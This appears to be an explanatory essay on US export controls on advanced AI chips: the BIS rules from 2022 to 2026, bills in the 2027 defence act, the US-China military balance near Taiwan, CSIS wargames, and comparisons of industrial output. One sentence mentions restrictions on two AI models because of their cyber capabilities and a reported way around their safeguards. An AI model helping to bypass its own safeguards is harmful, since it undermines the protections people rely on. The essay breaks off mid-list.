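# Can US Controls on Advanced Computing Preserve a Military Lead over China?

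## What is the argument, and what do the controls cover?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. It does this through export controls, which are government rules that forbid a sale or transfer abroad or require a licence for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. In November 2026 BIS extended them to computing power that Chinese companies rent in data centres outside China.

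Supporters defend the controls partly on military grounds. They argue that AI is becoming important to armed forces and depends on chips, so a country short of chips should end up with weaker forces than it would otherwise have. Critics answer that China makes far more steel, cement, ships and electronics than the United States, and that a lead in computing may matter little in a war that uses up ships and ammunition faster than factories can replace them.

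### The five claims

The military case for the controls is a chain of five claims:

1. The controls widen the computing gap, meaning the difference between the United States and China in compute, the processing power available for training and running AI models.
2. A wider computing gap slows Chinese AI.
3. Slower progress in AI leaves the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, weaker than it would otherwise be.
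4. That weakness is large enough to offset China's industrial weight.
5. The resulting military balance deters China from going to war.

Each claim presupposes the one before it, so the whole argument is weaker if any claim fails. If each claim has an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all of them are true is only about 33 per cent. The claims can also be true to different degrees. For example, the controls might open a large gap in compute but delay Chinese AI by just a few months, and armed forces may well take longer than that to bring new software into service. If a claim failed, the controls would lose their military justification, but a government could still want to stay ahead in AI for commercial reasons or because it worries about cyberattacks.

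Supporters have argued the first two claims most explicitly. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) called compute the likely "decisive factor" in the AI competition because developers with more of it can train larger models, run more experiments and deploy more powerful systems. Feith also argued that China's best AI chips are falling further behind America's, in significant part because of the controls. *Beyond Chips*, from the American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, adds that China has advantages in data, manufacturing capacity and skilled people, which leaves compute as one of the few inputs that is both scarce and open to control through the supply chain. This explains why Washington restricts chips, but it does not show how much chips matter in war. *Beyond Chips* assumes the link between AI and military power, and does not address the fourth and fifth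 claims.

### AI chips and the machines that make them

An AI chip is a processor that carries out a very large number of calculations at the same time. This design suits AI models much better than an ordinary computer processor does, because the models consist mostly of simple arithmetic on enormous tables of numbers. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, distinguishes two uses of the chips: training, in which developers build a model by processing vast amounts of data, and inference, the continuing work of running the finished model for its users. Both take a great deal of computing power, so a shortage of chips can limit how widely a country uses AI as well as how good its models are.

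The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed close to the processor. Without it, data would arrive too slowly, and much of the processor's arithmetic capacity would sit idle. This memory is in short supply, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

Manufacturing is the hardest step. AI chips contain billions of transistors each, and only a few companies have the plants and skill to make them. Those companies depend on chipmaking equipment, above all lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Other machines lay down thin films, etch them away and inspect the result. Five companies dominate the equipment market: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. According to figures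 that the American Action Forum cites, the United States accounts for 41 per cent of the value added in chipmaking equipment, and Europe and Japan for 24 per cent each.

Design and production are similarly concentrated. US companies such as Nvidia and AMD design the leading chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. At the end of 2025, chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon made up 96 per cent of global AI compute, again according to the American Action Forum. That figure groups chips by the company that designed them, regardless of who owns the data centre. A handful of friendly governments can therefore withhold advanced chips that China cannot easily buy elsewhere. They cannot do the same with mature chips, which are made with older, widely available processes, and the controls largely exclude these.

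### The rules from 2022 to early 2026

BIS issued the first of the present rules on 7 October 2022. It required licences for sending China certain advanced chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them. Nvidia responded with chips that did AI arithmetic as fast as the restricted ones but stayed within the limits because they exchanged data with other chips more slowly.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the rules by replacing the test of connection speed with one of arithmetic performance. Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, to fall just below the new thresholds. The 2023 changes also required exporters, from that November, to have a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company itself was located, as the trade law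 firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains. Sending them to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, required a licence.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) revised the controls on chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, and extended them to high-bandwidth memory. The foreign-produced direct product rule gives US controls much of their reach, because it allows them to apply to a product made entirely abroad if its manufacture depends on US technology or software. Since nearly every advanced chip plant uses some American equipment, the rule lets Washington regulate sales by foreign companies.

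The most ambitious rule came in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, set up a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. It also placed the first controls on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* summarizes the rule's purpose as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted security conditions. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

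In April 2025 the administration banned sales of the H20 to China, then reversed the ban a few months later. In January 2026 it loosened the controls further. BIS would now review license applications for the more powerful H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

### The rule of November 2026

The current rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, which means that it applies at once while BIS collects comments from the public, in this case until 19 January 2027. Its origin is unusual. BIS issued it, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's current term for what most people call AI.)

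The main part of the new rule concerns remote access. A Chinese AI company that rents computing power from a data centre in Malaysia, for example, can train a model on chips that never enter China. The rule addresses this by controlling the hardware. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or passes on advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to certain customers. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China.

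"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's published specifications put an H200 at a little under 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 760 H200s. Leading developers train their models on tens of thousands of chips or more, so the limit covers anything near the scale of frontier training but not ordinary business customers.

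Several provisions make the limit harder to avoid:

- The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, meaning sites that share work over a network as a unified whole.
- A licence requirement can arise after the original export, for instance when an operator switches chips from other customers to Chinese ones.
- US export rules normally ignore a foreign-made product that contains only a small share of American parts. Here no share is too small.
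- Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

The controls may still leave a gap, since a Chinese company could perhaps rent computing power below the threshold at many unconnected sites. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips must communicate constantly, but it might work quite well for inference. The legal position of past remote-access deals is also open to dispute. Morrison Foerster calls the government's assertions about them "significant but contestable".

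The second part adds licence requirements for advanced chips sent to, or moved within, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. BIS's stated reason was the risk that buyers there would divert chips to China. US companies operating in the five countries are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. These requirements complement the remote-access control in the first part, which depends on what the exporter knows about a data centre's future customers. They let BIS examine a sale beforehand, whatever the exporter knows.

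The third part is about chips that companies like TSMC manufacture to other firms' designs. A Chinese designer might order an AI chip while describing it as something else, so BIS already presumed that an advanced logic chip was a controlled data-centre chip, unless the designer had approved or authorised status or the manufacturer could show otherwise. The new rule gives manufacturers fewer ways to show otherwise, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

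Finally, the rule formally repeals most of the diffusion rule, including the category that covered model weights. The American Action Forum notes, however, that earlier in 2026 the government restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their cyber capabilities and a reported way around their safeguards.

### Three bills in the defence authorization act

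BIS can change its own rules at any time, as the reversals of 2025 showed, but Congress is close to writing some of the limits into law. Three bills, the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, are part of the House's final version of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the annual law that sets policy for the US military. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December 2026. A day later, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass the measures within days. Congress dropped a similar proposal, the GAIN AI Act, from the previous year's defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

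The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. Nvidia's Blackwell is one generation ahead of its H200. Congress would have 30 days to block a licence for less powerful but still advanced chips. The bill also addresses Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), which draws partly on Bloomberg's reporting.

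The 30-day review is probably the weaker of the two main provisions. Khawam traces it to the law on arms sales, under which members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval in 50 years. None has blocked a sale, because overriding a president's veto takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers. The review would mostly make controversial sales public and politically risky. The ban on the strongest chips needs no such vote. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, by 42 votes to 2, also banned some less powerful, newly marketed chips to stop companies from repeating what Nvidia had done with the H20.

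The Chip Security Act is meant to curb smuggling. Faisal reports that it would require the Commerce Department to write rules making companies keep track of the advanced AI chips they ship abroad, either by tracking the chips' location or by checking inventories. Chip companies would also have to report suspected misuse.

The MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment. It would give allied governments 150 days to align their controls with those of the US, and it would restrict sales and servicing by foreign manufacturers such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. These machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so restricting servicing can affect equipment that China already owns. According to Faisal, negotiators replaced an earlier draft's ban on servicing restricted tools in China with a requirement that companies get US permission.

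### What the controls are for

BIS said the purpose of its November rule was to ensure that "sensitive technologies are not exploited in ways that threaten U.S. national security". That wording is broad enough to cover at least three aims, and officials and legislators often switch between them.

The narrowest aim is to deny the PLA specific items. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales took this approach by requiring exporters to certify, among other things, that their Chinese customers screened their own clients to keep the military from using the chips. But chips can change hands once inside China, and likely buyers have military ties. The US Defense Department lists the internet company Tencent, for example, as a "Chinese Military Company". Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, whom Khawam quotes, saw "significant verification challenges" in the certificates.

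If Washington cannot separate military from civilian buyers, it has a reason to restrict both, which leads to the second aim of slowing Chinese AI in general. Morrison Foerster read the whole series of rules since 2022 as a long effort to limit the compute that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier models, including civilian ones.

The third aim is to keep the largest possible lead. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, announced it in September 2022, shortly before the first rule. He said the United States had earlier been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but that this was no longer enough in advanced logic and memory chips. The January version of the AI OVERWATCH Act had a similar goal. It would have frozen new chip licences until the administration gave Congress a strategy for maintaining the American lead in AI.

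The public seems to favour a military purpose of some kind. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported on a survey that the Ronald Reagan Institute published in December 2026. In the survey, 64 per cent of Americans wanted chip trade policy to prioritise preventing a Chinese military advantage in AI, and 24 per cent preferred to let US firms sell abroad. The question did not distinguish between the three aims.

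They call for different tests, though. Denying items to the PLA can fail even if China as a whole remains very short of compute, because a military project may need only a few thousand chips and the state can give it priority. Slowing Chinese AI depends on the country's total supply, which a large domestic chip industry would affect far more than a few smuggled shipments. Because a lead is relative, the United States can extend it by building more data centres at home, with or without export controls, and can lose it if its own progress stalls, even while the controls work.

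## Does the United States still hold a military lead over China?

The United States could be the stronger military power worldwide and still lose a war over Taiwan. It can send large forces to almost any part of the world and keep them there for months, which China cannot yet do. Many American weapons are also better, one for one, than their Chinese equivalents. But China has more warships, and in a war over Taiwan it would fight next to its own coast. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, while Guam, the nearest US territory with major bases, is some 2,700 kilometres from Taiwan.

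American planners want to deter such a war more than any other. China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. China's leader, Xi Jinping, has set the PLA modernization goals for 2027, which US officials interpret largely as a deadline for being able to win a war over Taiwan. The deadline does not mean that Xi has decided to attack that year.

Two official American assessments provide much of the public evidence. The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) is the latest in a series of annual reports to Congress. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body created by Congress, released its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) in November 2026. Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, points out that many of the Pentagon's figures reflect developments only up to late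 2024 or early 2025.

### Ships and submarines

China has the larger navy by number of ships. In its 2024 report on China's military, the Pentagon counted more than 370 Chinese ships and submarines and expected 435 by 2030. *U.S. Navy* (Sadler, 2026), an assessment for the conservative Heritage Foundation, put the American fleet at 287 warships, down from 297 in the foundation's 2024 edition.

In these totals, a small Chinese frigate counts the same as a large American destroyer. American warships are bigger on average, and the US fleet carries more missiles. But the US Navy has to spread its ships across several oceans, while China keeps most of its fleet close to home. The totals therefore understate American strength worldwide, but are less misleading about the first weeks of a war in the western Pacific.

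The American lead in aircraft carriers is clearer. The United States has 11, all nuclear-powered, while China has three, none nuclear-powered. The Pentagon expects China to have nine by 2035, according to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*. Carriers are most useful far from home, where a country has no airfields. Near Taiwan they are much more exposed. Freymann and Halem (2026), in *The Arsenal of Democracy*, note that US carriers would have to come within range of Chinese missiles to affect the fighting, especially while long-range munitions are scarce. China's carriers are vulnerable too, but mainly to submarines. A report described in The Star's *Why submarine attacks may prove to be the Achilles' heel* (2026) found that the PLA Navy still lagged behind the United States in undersea warfare.

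Submarines are probably the most important American advantage in a war over Taiwan, because they can approach an invasion fleet without first defeating China's missiles and aircraft. All American submarines are nuclear-powered, so they can stay submerged for months and cross the Pacific without refuelling. Rear Admiral Brookes told the Commission that China has more than 60 submarines (*RADM Brookes Testimony*, 2026). Most are conventionally powered. The television station KEYT, citing the reference work *The Military Balance*, reported 46 of these. They have a shorter range, but the best are very quiet, and they would not have far to travel to reach Taiwan.

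Chinese officers have described the gap. The Maritime Executive's *China Is Preparing to Counter U.S. Submarine Surveillance System* summarized an article by a Chinese naval captain and his co-authors, who thought it extremely likely that the United States would detect Chinese submarines leaving port because of a network of seabed sensors, surveillance ships and other systems. Officers who want a larger budget have a reason to exaggerate the threat, but Brookes also reported this worry among PLA academics in March 2026.

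China is trying to narrow the gap by improving its own submarines and by finding American ones. It is building what public reports call an "Underwater Great Wall", a network of fixed and mobile sensors and unmanned vehicles. Vice Admiral Seif (2026), in *VADM Seif Testimony*, expected American submarines to lose some of their stealth as a result, particularly near narrow passages, but did not expect the sea to become transparent. The Commission's chairman, Randall Schriver, similarly told Demarest (2026), in *China "eroding" U.S. military subsea advantage*, that the United States still had an edge but that its "decisive advantage" was eroding.

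The size of the American submarine force is a separate problem. Freymann and Halem count fewer than 50 attack submarines against a requirement of 66, and say less than 60 per cent are operational at any given time. That would leave fewer than 30 available worldwide, and only some of those would be near Taiwan when a war began. The readiness figure may now be too low. NTD's *US Boosts Submarine Readiness Ahead of Possible China-Taiwan Conflict* (2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service had found submarine readiness at its highest in over a decade.

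### Aircraft, missiles and space

The United States has the world's largest force of combat aircraft, including stealth bombers that can take off from bases beyond the reach of most Chinese missiles. China has the third largest, with about 2,400 aircraft according to the Pentagon's 2024 report. But range and bases matter as much as numbers. China has dozens of airfields from which fighters can reach Taiwan, while the United States has only a few, mostly in Japan and all within range of Chinese missiles.

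Those missiles are the main reason a war near China would differ from recent American wars, in which US aircraft and ships operated from bases that the enemy could seldom damage. One of them, the DF-26, can strike targets about 3,000 to 5,500 kilometres away, including Guam and, in principle, aircraft carriers at sea. China also has about 900 short-range ballistic missiles, most of them within range of Taiwan. The Washington Times (2026), citing a US general's testimony, reported that this number had not changed over the past year and that China's other ballistic and cruise missile forces had stayed level or declined. However, newer missiles may be more accurate or harder to intercept.

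American missiles may be better individually, but the United States has few of the most relevant kind. Freymann and Halem estimate that it has only around 400 specialized long-range anti-ship missiles. The exact number is secret, so they extrapolated from published deliveries. They warn that US forces could run out of missiles within weeks in a major war.

The United States leads China in launching satellites and in building large constellations of small ones. But its forces depend more on satellites than China's do, because they would fight an ocean away from home. China could watch the waters around Taiwan with coastal radars and drones even if it lost many of its satellites. It also has several weapons for attacking American satellites, including lasers, jammers and ground-launched interceptor missiles. A larger American presence in space would therefore not necessarily give the United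 States a better view of the battlefield.

### Nuclear weapons

The United States has a large numerical lead in nuclear weapons. Its stockpile is about 3,700 warheads, while the Pentagon puts China's in the low 600s, up from the low 200s around 2020. China had been adding about 100 warheads a year, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported the Pentagon's finding that the total had probably stayed in the low 600s. The Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030.

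This lead may matter little in a war over Taiwan. If a few hundred Chinese warheads survived an American first strike, they could destroy many American cities. A larger and more varied Chinese arsenal could also make a US president more cautious about intervening, even if the United States still had far more warheads. Freymann and Halem see signs that China is developing options for limited nuclear use, which might help deter US intervention.

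### Wargames of a Taiwan war

Wargames are meant to show how the forces would interact, which comparisons by category do not. People play the commanders on each side, and rules and models determine the results of their moves. The best-known public series comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

In *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham simulated a Chinese invasion of Taiwan set in 2026. They ran the game 24 times, changing the assumptions between runs. China opened with a bombardment that destroyed most of Taiwan's navy and air force. It then sent troops across the strait by landing ship, civilian ferry and aircraft.

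The invasion failed in most scenarios. Chinese troops got ashore, but American submarines, bombers and fighters sank so many of their supply ships that the troops could not take the island. Both sides suffered heavy losses. The United States typically lost two aircraft carriers, 10 to 20 other large warships and hundreds of aircraft, most of them destroyed on the ground by Chinese missiles. About 3,200 American troops died in three weeks. China lost about 138 major ships, 155 combat aircraft and 10,000 troops.

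The result depended on several conditions:

- Taiwan's own army had to keep fighting. If it gave up, American help would come too late.
- The United States had to join the war directly and quickly. In the version where Taiwan fought alone, China won.
- Japan had to let US forces fight from bases on its territory.
- The United States needed enough long-range missiles to attack Chinese ships from outside the range of China's air defences. The outcome was sensitive to whether one widely available American missile, designed for targets on land, could also hit ships.

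Only the last condition is mainly about technology. Two of the others are political decisions that nobody can make with certainty in advance, and the first depends partly on the morale of Taiwan's army.

For *Confronting Armageddon* (2024), a later report in the series, CSIS and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran 15 games of an invasion in 2028 to study the use of nuclear weapons. The pressure to use them was greatest when the Chinese players faced a defeat that might threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. American success in the conventional war could therefore increase the risk of nuclear use.

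*Lights Out?* (2025) simulated a blockade of Taiwan in 26 war games. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, and its natural gas would last only about ten days. American convoys could bring in supplies, but with considerable losses, and both sides came under pressure to escalate. The Commission's latest report warned that China was developing the means to blockade or quarantine Taiwan, which might let it achieve its aims without a full invasion, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (張, 2026, *美國會報告揭中國正結合多重手段加大對台灣施壓「恐擾亂全球半導體供應」*). Even if the US Navy could sink an invasion fleet, it might struggle to keep Taiwan supplied for months.

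These games are better evidence about what matters in a war than about who would win. The 24 runs of the first game shared the same basic model, so an error in the model would affect all of them. Its designers also used unclassified information, much of it now at least four years old. Still, they published their assumptions, so critics can check how much the result depends on each one.

### The case for a narrowing lead

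Freymann and Halem judge that the United States would probably win a large war with China today, "albeit at significant cost", and cite the 2023 game as support. They add that the US margin is shrinking. In their view, the United States still has its technological edge but has difficulty producing and maintaining enough of its best equipment for a long war.

They give most weight to scouting, their term for finding and tracking the enemy's forces. In a naval war, the side that finds the other first can usually fire first, and a successful early strike may destroy ships that take years to replace. They argue that an American force that could scout when China's could not might do well even if it were behind in other areas. But if China disabled American scouting at the start, extra American ships and aircraft would help little. This is a risk because much of American scouting depends on a small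 number of satellites.

Freymann and Halem consider logistics the weakest part of the American system. US forces in the western Pacific receive most of their supplies through a few large ports and airfields, all obvious targets. The ships in the government's cargo reserve are more than 45 years old on average. China might therefore try to prolong a war that it could not win quickly. If the United States had to assign submarines and warships to protect its supply ships, fewer would be available to attack the Chinese fleet.

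This optimism is cautious and applies mainly to a short war. Freymann and Halem think that unless the United States and its allies build up their missile stocks, they will "very likely lose" a war they don't win quickly. They also recommend a large programme of investment in submarines, drones and munitions, and the case for it is strongest if the US lead is shrinking but still recoverable. They may still be right, but the same facts could support a gloomier or a more confident reading.

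### Is the lead near Taiwan already gone?

The Commission on the National Defense Strategy, a bipartisan group that Congress appointed, concluded in 2024 that China had "largely negated" the American military advantage in the western Pacific. Pete Hegseth said the same year, before becoming defence secretary, that the United States lost to China every time in the Pentagon's wargames. Outsiders cannot check this because the games are secret. Military planners often use wargames to look for weaknesses, so they may choose harder conditions than they expect to face.

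The pessimists' most concrete evidence concerns air bases. In *Cratering Effects* (2024), Kelly Grieco and colleagues at the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, modelled Chinese missile attacks on runways. They found that China could stop American fighters from using bases in Japan for about the first 12 days of a war, which might be long enough to decide an invasion.

But the CSIS game also assumed devastating attacks on air bases, and the invasion still usually failed. The two findings are compatible because China and the United States would have different tasks. To conquer Taiwan, China would have to move a large army across the water and keep it supplied. The United States would only have to sink enough of the ships, and it could do much of this with submarines and with bombers from distant bases. The United States could therefore lose control of the air and sea around Taiwan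 without China gaining enough control to invade.

The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as a lead. If it means being able to operate freely near China's coast, as the US Navy did in the 1990s, then the United States has lost it. The public evidence is more favourable to the United States on whether it can still defeat an invasion.

### Chinese weaknesses

Other analysts think such assessments overrate the PLA. It has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, and it has never fought a large naval war. An invasion of Taiwan would require its army, navy, air force and missile units to work together under fire, which is among the hardest tasks for any military. Timothy Heath of the research organization RAND argued in 2025 that the PLA's modernization served mainly to keep the Communist Party in power, and that its readiness for war remained doubtful.

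American forces have much more recent experience than China's, including operations in the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz. In July 2026, US Navy captains Al Collins and Kevin Eyer wrote for the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC) that the navy had performed very well in these operations, but warned that this did not prove it could sustain a long war against an equal opponent.

Purges have added to doubts about Chinese command. CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military* counts more than 100 senior officers who have lost their posts or disappeared from view since 2022. They include General Zhang Youxia, then the PLA's highest-ranking officer. *State Media Signaled Purges Prior to Zhang Youxia's Demise* (Hope 2026) traces his fall through hints in the military's newspaper. Corruption may have affected equipment as well as appointments, and new commanders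 need time to learn their jobs. Officers who fear investigation may also hesitate to give Xi bad news about the PLA's readiness, which could make a war more likely if it left him overconfident.

The Pentagon does not expect the purges to stop China's progress. Erickson summarizes its view as being that the purges have reduced readiness for now but could eventually produce a more disciplined and capable force. Training has continued. Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) reported the Pentagon's finding that in 2024 China rehearsed important parts of an attack on Taiwan, including striking US forces in the Pacific and blocking ports. Zhang fell after the Pentagon published its assessment, so it does not cover the later stages of the purge.

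Transport across the strait is a more tangible weakness for China. The Pentagon noted in the 2021 edition of its report on China's military that China was not building the large number of landing ships needed for a direct assault on Taiwan's beaches. China has since practised with civilian ferries and built special barges that can serve as temporary piers. These add a lot of capacity, but they are slow and easy to hit, and most ferries need a port or pier to unload. These limits would seriously hinder an invasion but would hardly matter in a blockade, because China would not need to land troops.

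### How durable the lead looks

The evidence suggests that the United States still has a clear lead worldwide and could probably defeat an invasion of Taiwan, though it would lose more large warships than it has in any war since 1945. Its chances are less certain in a long war or against a blockade.

The US advantage near Taiwan rests mainly on submarines, the ability to find Chinese ships, access to bases in Japan, and China's inexperience. Submarines are likely to remain useful for years, because the sea is hard to search and China's sensors are improving only gradually. The size of the submarine fleet is a bigger concern. American shipyards have delivered 1.1 to 1.2 attack submarines a year since 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service. At 1.2 a year and a service life of about 33 years, the fleet would eventually shrink to around 40.

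The other supports of the US lead could weaken faster. Japan's government could refuse to let US forces use bases there in a crisis, and China could disable important satellites in the first hours of a war. China's lack of combat experience may last until a war begins, but neither side can measure it beforehand, so it is a poor basis for planning.

Most of this advantage is older than the export controls. The United States had its nuclear submarines, its stealth bombers and its alliance with Japan long before 2022. To help preserve the lead near Taiwan, the controls would mainly have to slow China's efforts to overcome these strengths, for example by making it harder for China to pick out a submarine in a mass of sensor data.

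## How do the two countries compare in steel, cement, ships and electronics?

China makes about 12 times as much steel as the United States and 20 times as much cement. It delivers more than half of the world's new merchant ships, while American yards deliver almost none. The ratios that critics of the chip controls rely on are therefore roughly right, but they mostly cover civilian goods. The gap is much narrower for warships, and including US allies narrows most of the civilian gaps too.

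The steel figures below come from *World Steel in Figures 2026* (2026), the yearbook of the industry association worldsteel. The cement figures are output estimates that Hatfield (2026) made for the US Geological Survey in *Cement*. The ship figures come from the Japan Ship Exporters' Association's *Current Status of Japan Shipbuilding Industry*, except the one for US output in 2025. In *Charting a New Course*, Funaiole (2026) told a House subcommittee that this output was "effectively none". The manufacturing shares are World Bank data reported by Aris (2026) in *China and Russia cement their grip on global manufacturing*.

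The figures in the last four rows are rougher. They draw on China's industry ministry for smartphones, the research firm TrendForce and the US Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) for chips, the International Energy Agency (IEA) for batteries, and industry estimates for drones.

| Product | China | United States | China ÷ US | China ÷ US and allies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude steel, 2025 | 960.8 million tonnes | 81.9 million tonnes | 11.7 | 2.7 | worldsteel |
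| Cement, 2025 | 1,700 million tonnes | 84 million tonnes | 20 | 10 | Hatfield |
| Merchant ships delivered, 2025 | 38.0 million gross tons | almost none | no useful ratio | 1.2 | JSEA, Funaiole |
| Share of world manufacturing, by value | 28% | 17% | 1.6 | 0.8 | Aris |
| Smartphones, 2024 | 1.25 billion | almost none | no useful ratio | – | Industry ministry |
| Mature chips, share of world capacity | 29% (2023) | under 10% (2019) | about 3 | – | TrendForce, SIA |
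| Lithium-ion batteries, share of world output | over 75% | under 10% | over 7 | – | IEA |
| Small civilian drones, share of world market | about 70% or more | a few per cent | over 10 | – | Industry estimates |

In the fifth column, "allies" means Japan, South Korea and Europe, where the sources list them. The cement ratio leaves out Europe, and the manufacturing ratio leaves out South Korea and European countries outside the eurozone, so both overstate China's position.

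### Steel and cement

Crude steel is steel in its first solid form, before mills roll it into plate, beams or sheet. The total includes every grade, so a tonne of reinforcing bar for a block of flats counts as much as a tonne of high-strength plate for a submarine. Chinese output depends heavily on construction. The OECD found that Chinese steel demand fell 6.9 per cent in 2025 because of the continuing property slump. Production also fell by 44 million tonnes, more than half of what the United States makes in a year, but this did not slow China's naval shipbuilding.

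Navies use very little steel compared with what national steel industries produce. China's four largest yards produced 39 warships between 2019 and 2023, displacing a combined 550,000 tonnes, according to a CSIS study reported by the Deccan Herald. Even if steel had made up all of that weight, American mills could have supplied it in two and a half days. The US Navy is short of shipyard space, skilled workers and specialised parts, which more steel would not provide. Cheap steel does help China's yards commercially by letting them undercut foreign rivals.

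China's steel output depends on imported iron ore, which made up about 82 per cent of the ore it used in 2024, based on worldsteel's figures. The largest exporter by far was Australia, a US ally. The United States mines more ore than it uses and makes 71 per cent of its steel in electric furnaces, which mostly melt scrap. A war that stopped ore shipments would therefore hurt Chinese steelmaking much more than American. China could still supply its arms factories from stockpiles, scrap and its own mines, because those factories need only a small part of the country's steel.

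Cement is the standard proxy for concrete, which builders mix close to where they need it. Cement output follows construction even more closely than steel output does. Global Cement, a trade magazine, warns that data for China can be unreliable.

Militaries use concrete for runways, bunkers and aircraft shelters. In *Concrete Sky* (2025), Thomas Shugart and Timothy Walton counted more than 3,000 aircraft shelters at Chinese military airfields, over twice as many as in the early 2010s. The United States had built very few near Taiwan in the same period. This difference reflects what the two governments chose to build, since either country could easily supply the cement. If each Chinese shelter took 1,000 tonnes, which is probably an overestimate, all of them would use less than one day of China's cement output, or about two weeks of America's.

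Cement is too heavy and too cheap, at about $160 a tonne at an American plant, to carry far by road, but ships can take it much further. Net imports cover 21 per cent of US consumption, and Turkey is the largest supplier. American plants could also produce more. In 2025 they made 69 million tonnes of clinker, the material they grind into cement, with capacity for about 100 million.

### Electronics, chips, batteries and drones

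China's manufacturing sector as a whole is only 1.6 times the size of America's in the World Bank's figures. These measure value added, which is the value of what factories produce minus the cost of the materials and parts they buy. A jet engine therefore counts for much more than the same weight of steel, a difference that tonnage misses. But value added can understate China's physical output, because many goods are cheaper there and a dollar of Chinese output may represent more shells or trucks than a dollar of American output.

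The trend favours China on either measure. Its share of world manufacturing has more than tripled since 2004, while the US share has fallen from 22 to 17 per cent. The UN's industrial development organisation, UNIDO, projects that the US share will drop to 11 per cent by 2030, according to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that favours industrial policy (ITIF, 2025). That would be a larger fall in a few years than the World Bank recorded over two decades, so the projection is better treated as a warning than as a forecast.

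Electronics sales figures can greatly overstate what a country contributes, because the sales value of a phone includes its imported parts. Yuqing Xing and Neal Detert (2010), in *How the iPhone Widens the United States Trade Deficit with the People's Republic of China*, calculated that Chinese assembly accounted for only $6.50 of the roughly $179 it cost to make an iPhone 3G. Xing later estimated that China contributed about a quarter of the cost of the 2017 iPhone X. By then Chinese companies were supplying many parts as well as assembling the phones. Assembly work may also have military value, since a country that can build small electronic devices by the hundred million should be able to build a lot of drones.

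For mature chips, the table shows capacity, which is what plants could make if they ran full time. It counts plants by location, so foreign-owned factories in China add to the Chinese share. Mature chips go into cars, appliances and much military equipment. The United States and its partners lead in AI chips.

The battery and drone industries both have fairly direct military uses, although most of the batteries in the table are for cars and most of the drones are for photography, farming and similar work. Ukraine and Russia have used millions of small drones, many of them with Chinese motors and batteries. American manufacturers have also depended on these Chinese parts. When China imposed sanctions on Skydio, a leading US drone company, in October 2024, Skydio had to ration batteries to one per drone.

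### Which industries matter for national power?

ITIF's *Assessing the Clout of US National Power Industries vs. China* offers one way to separate the important industries from the rest. It sorts 970 American industries into four groups:

- **Defence industries**, such as ammunition, missiles and warships.
- **Dual-use industries**, such as semiconductors, aerospace and machine tools, which a rival could use for leverage and which would be hard to rebuild once lost.
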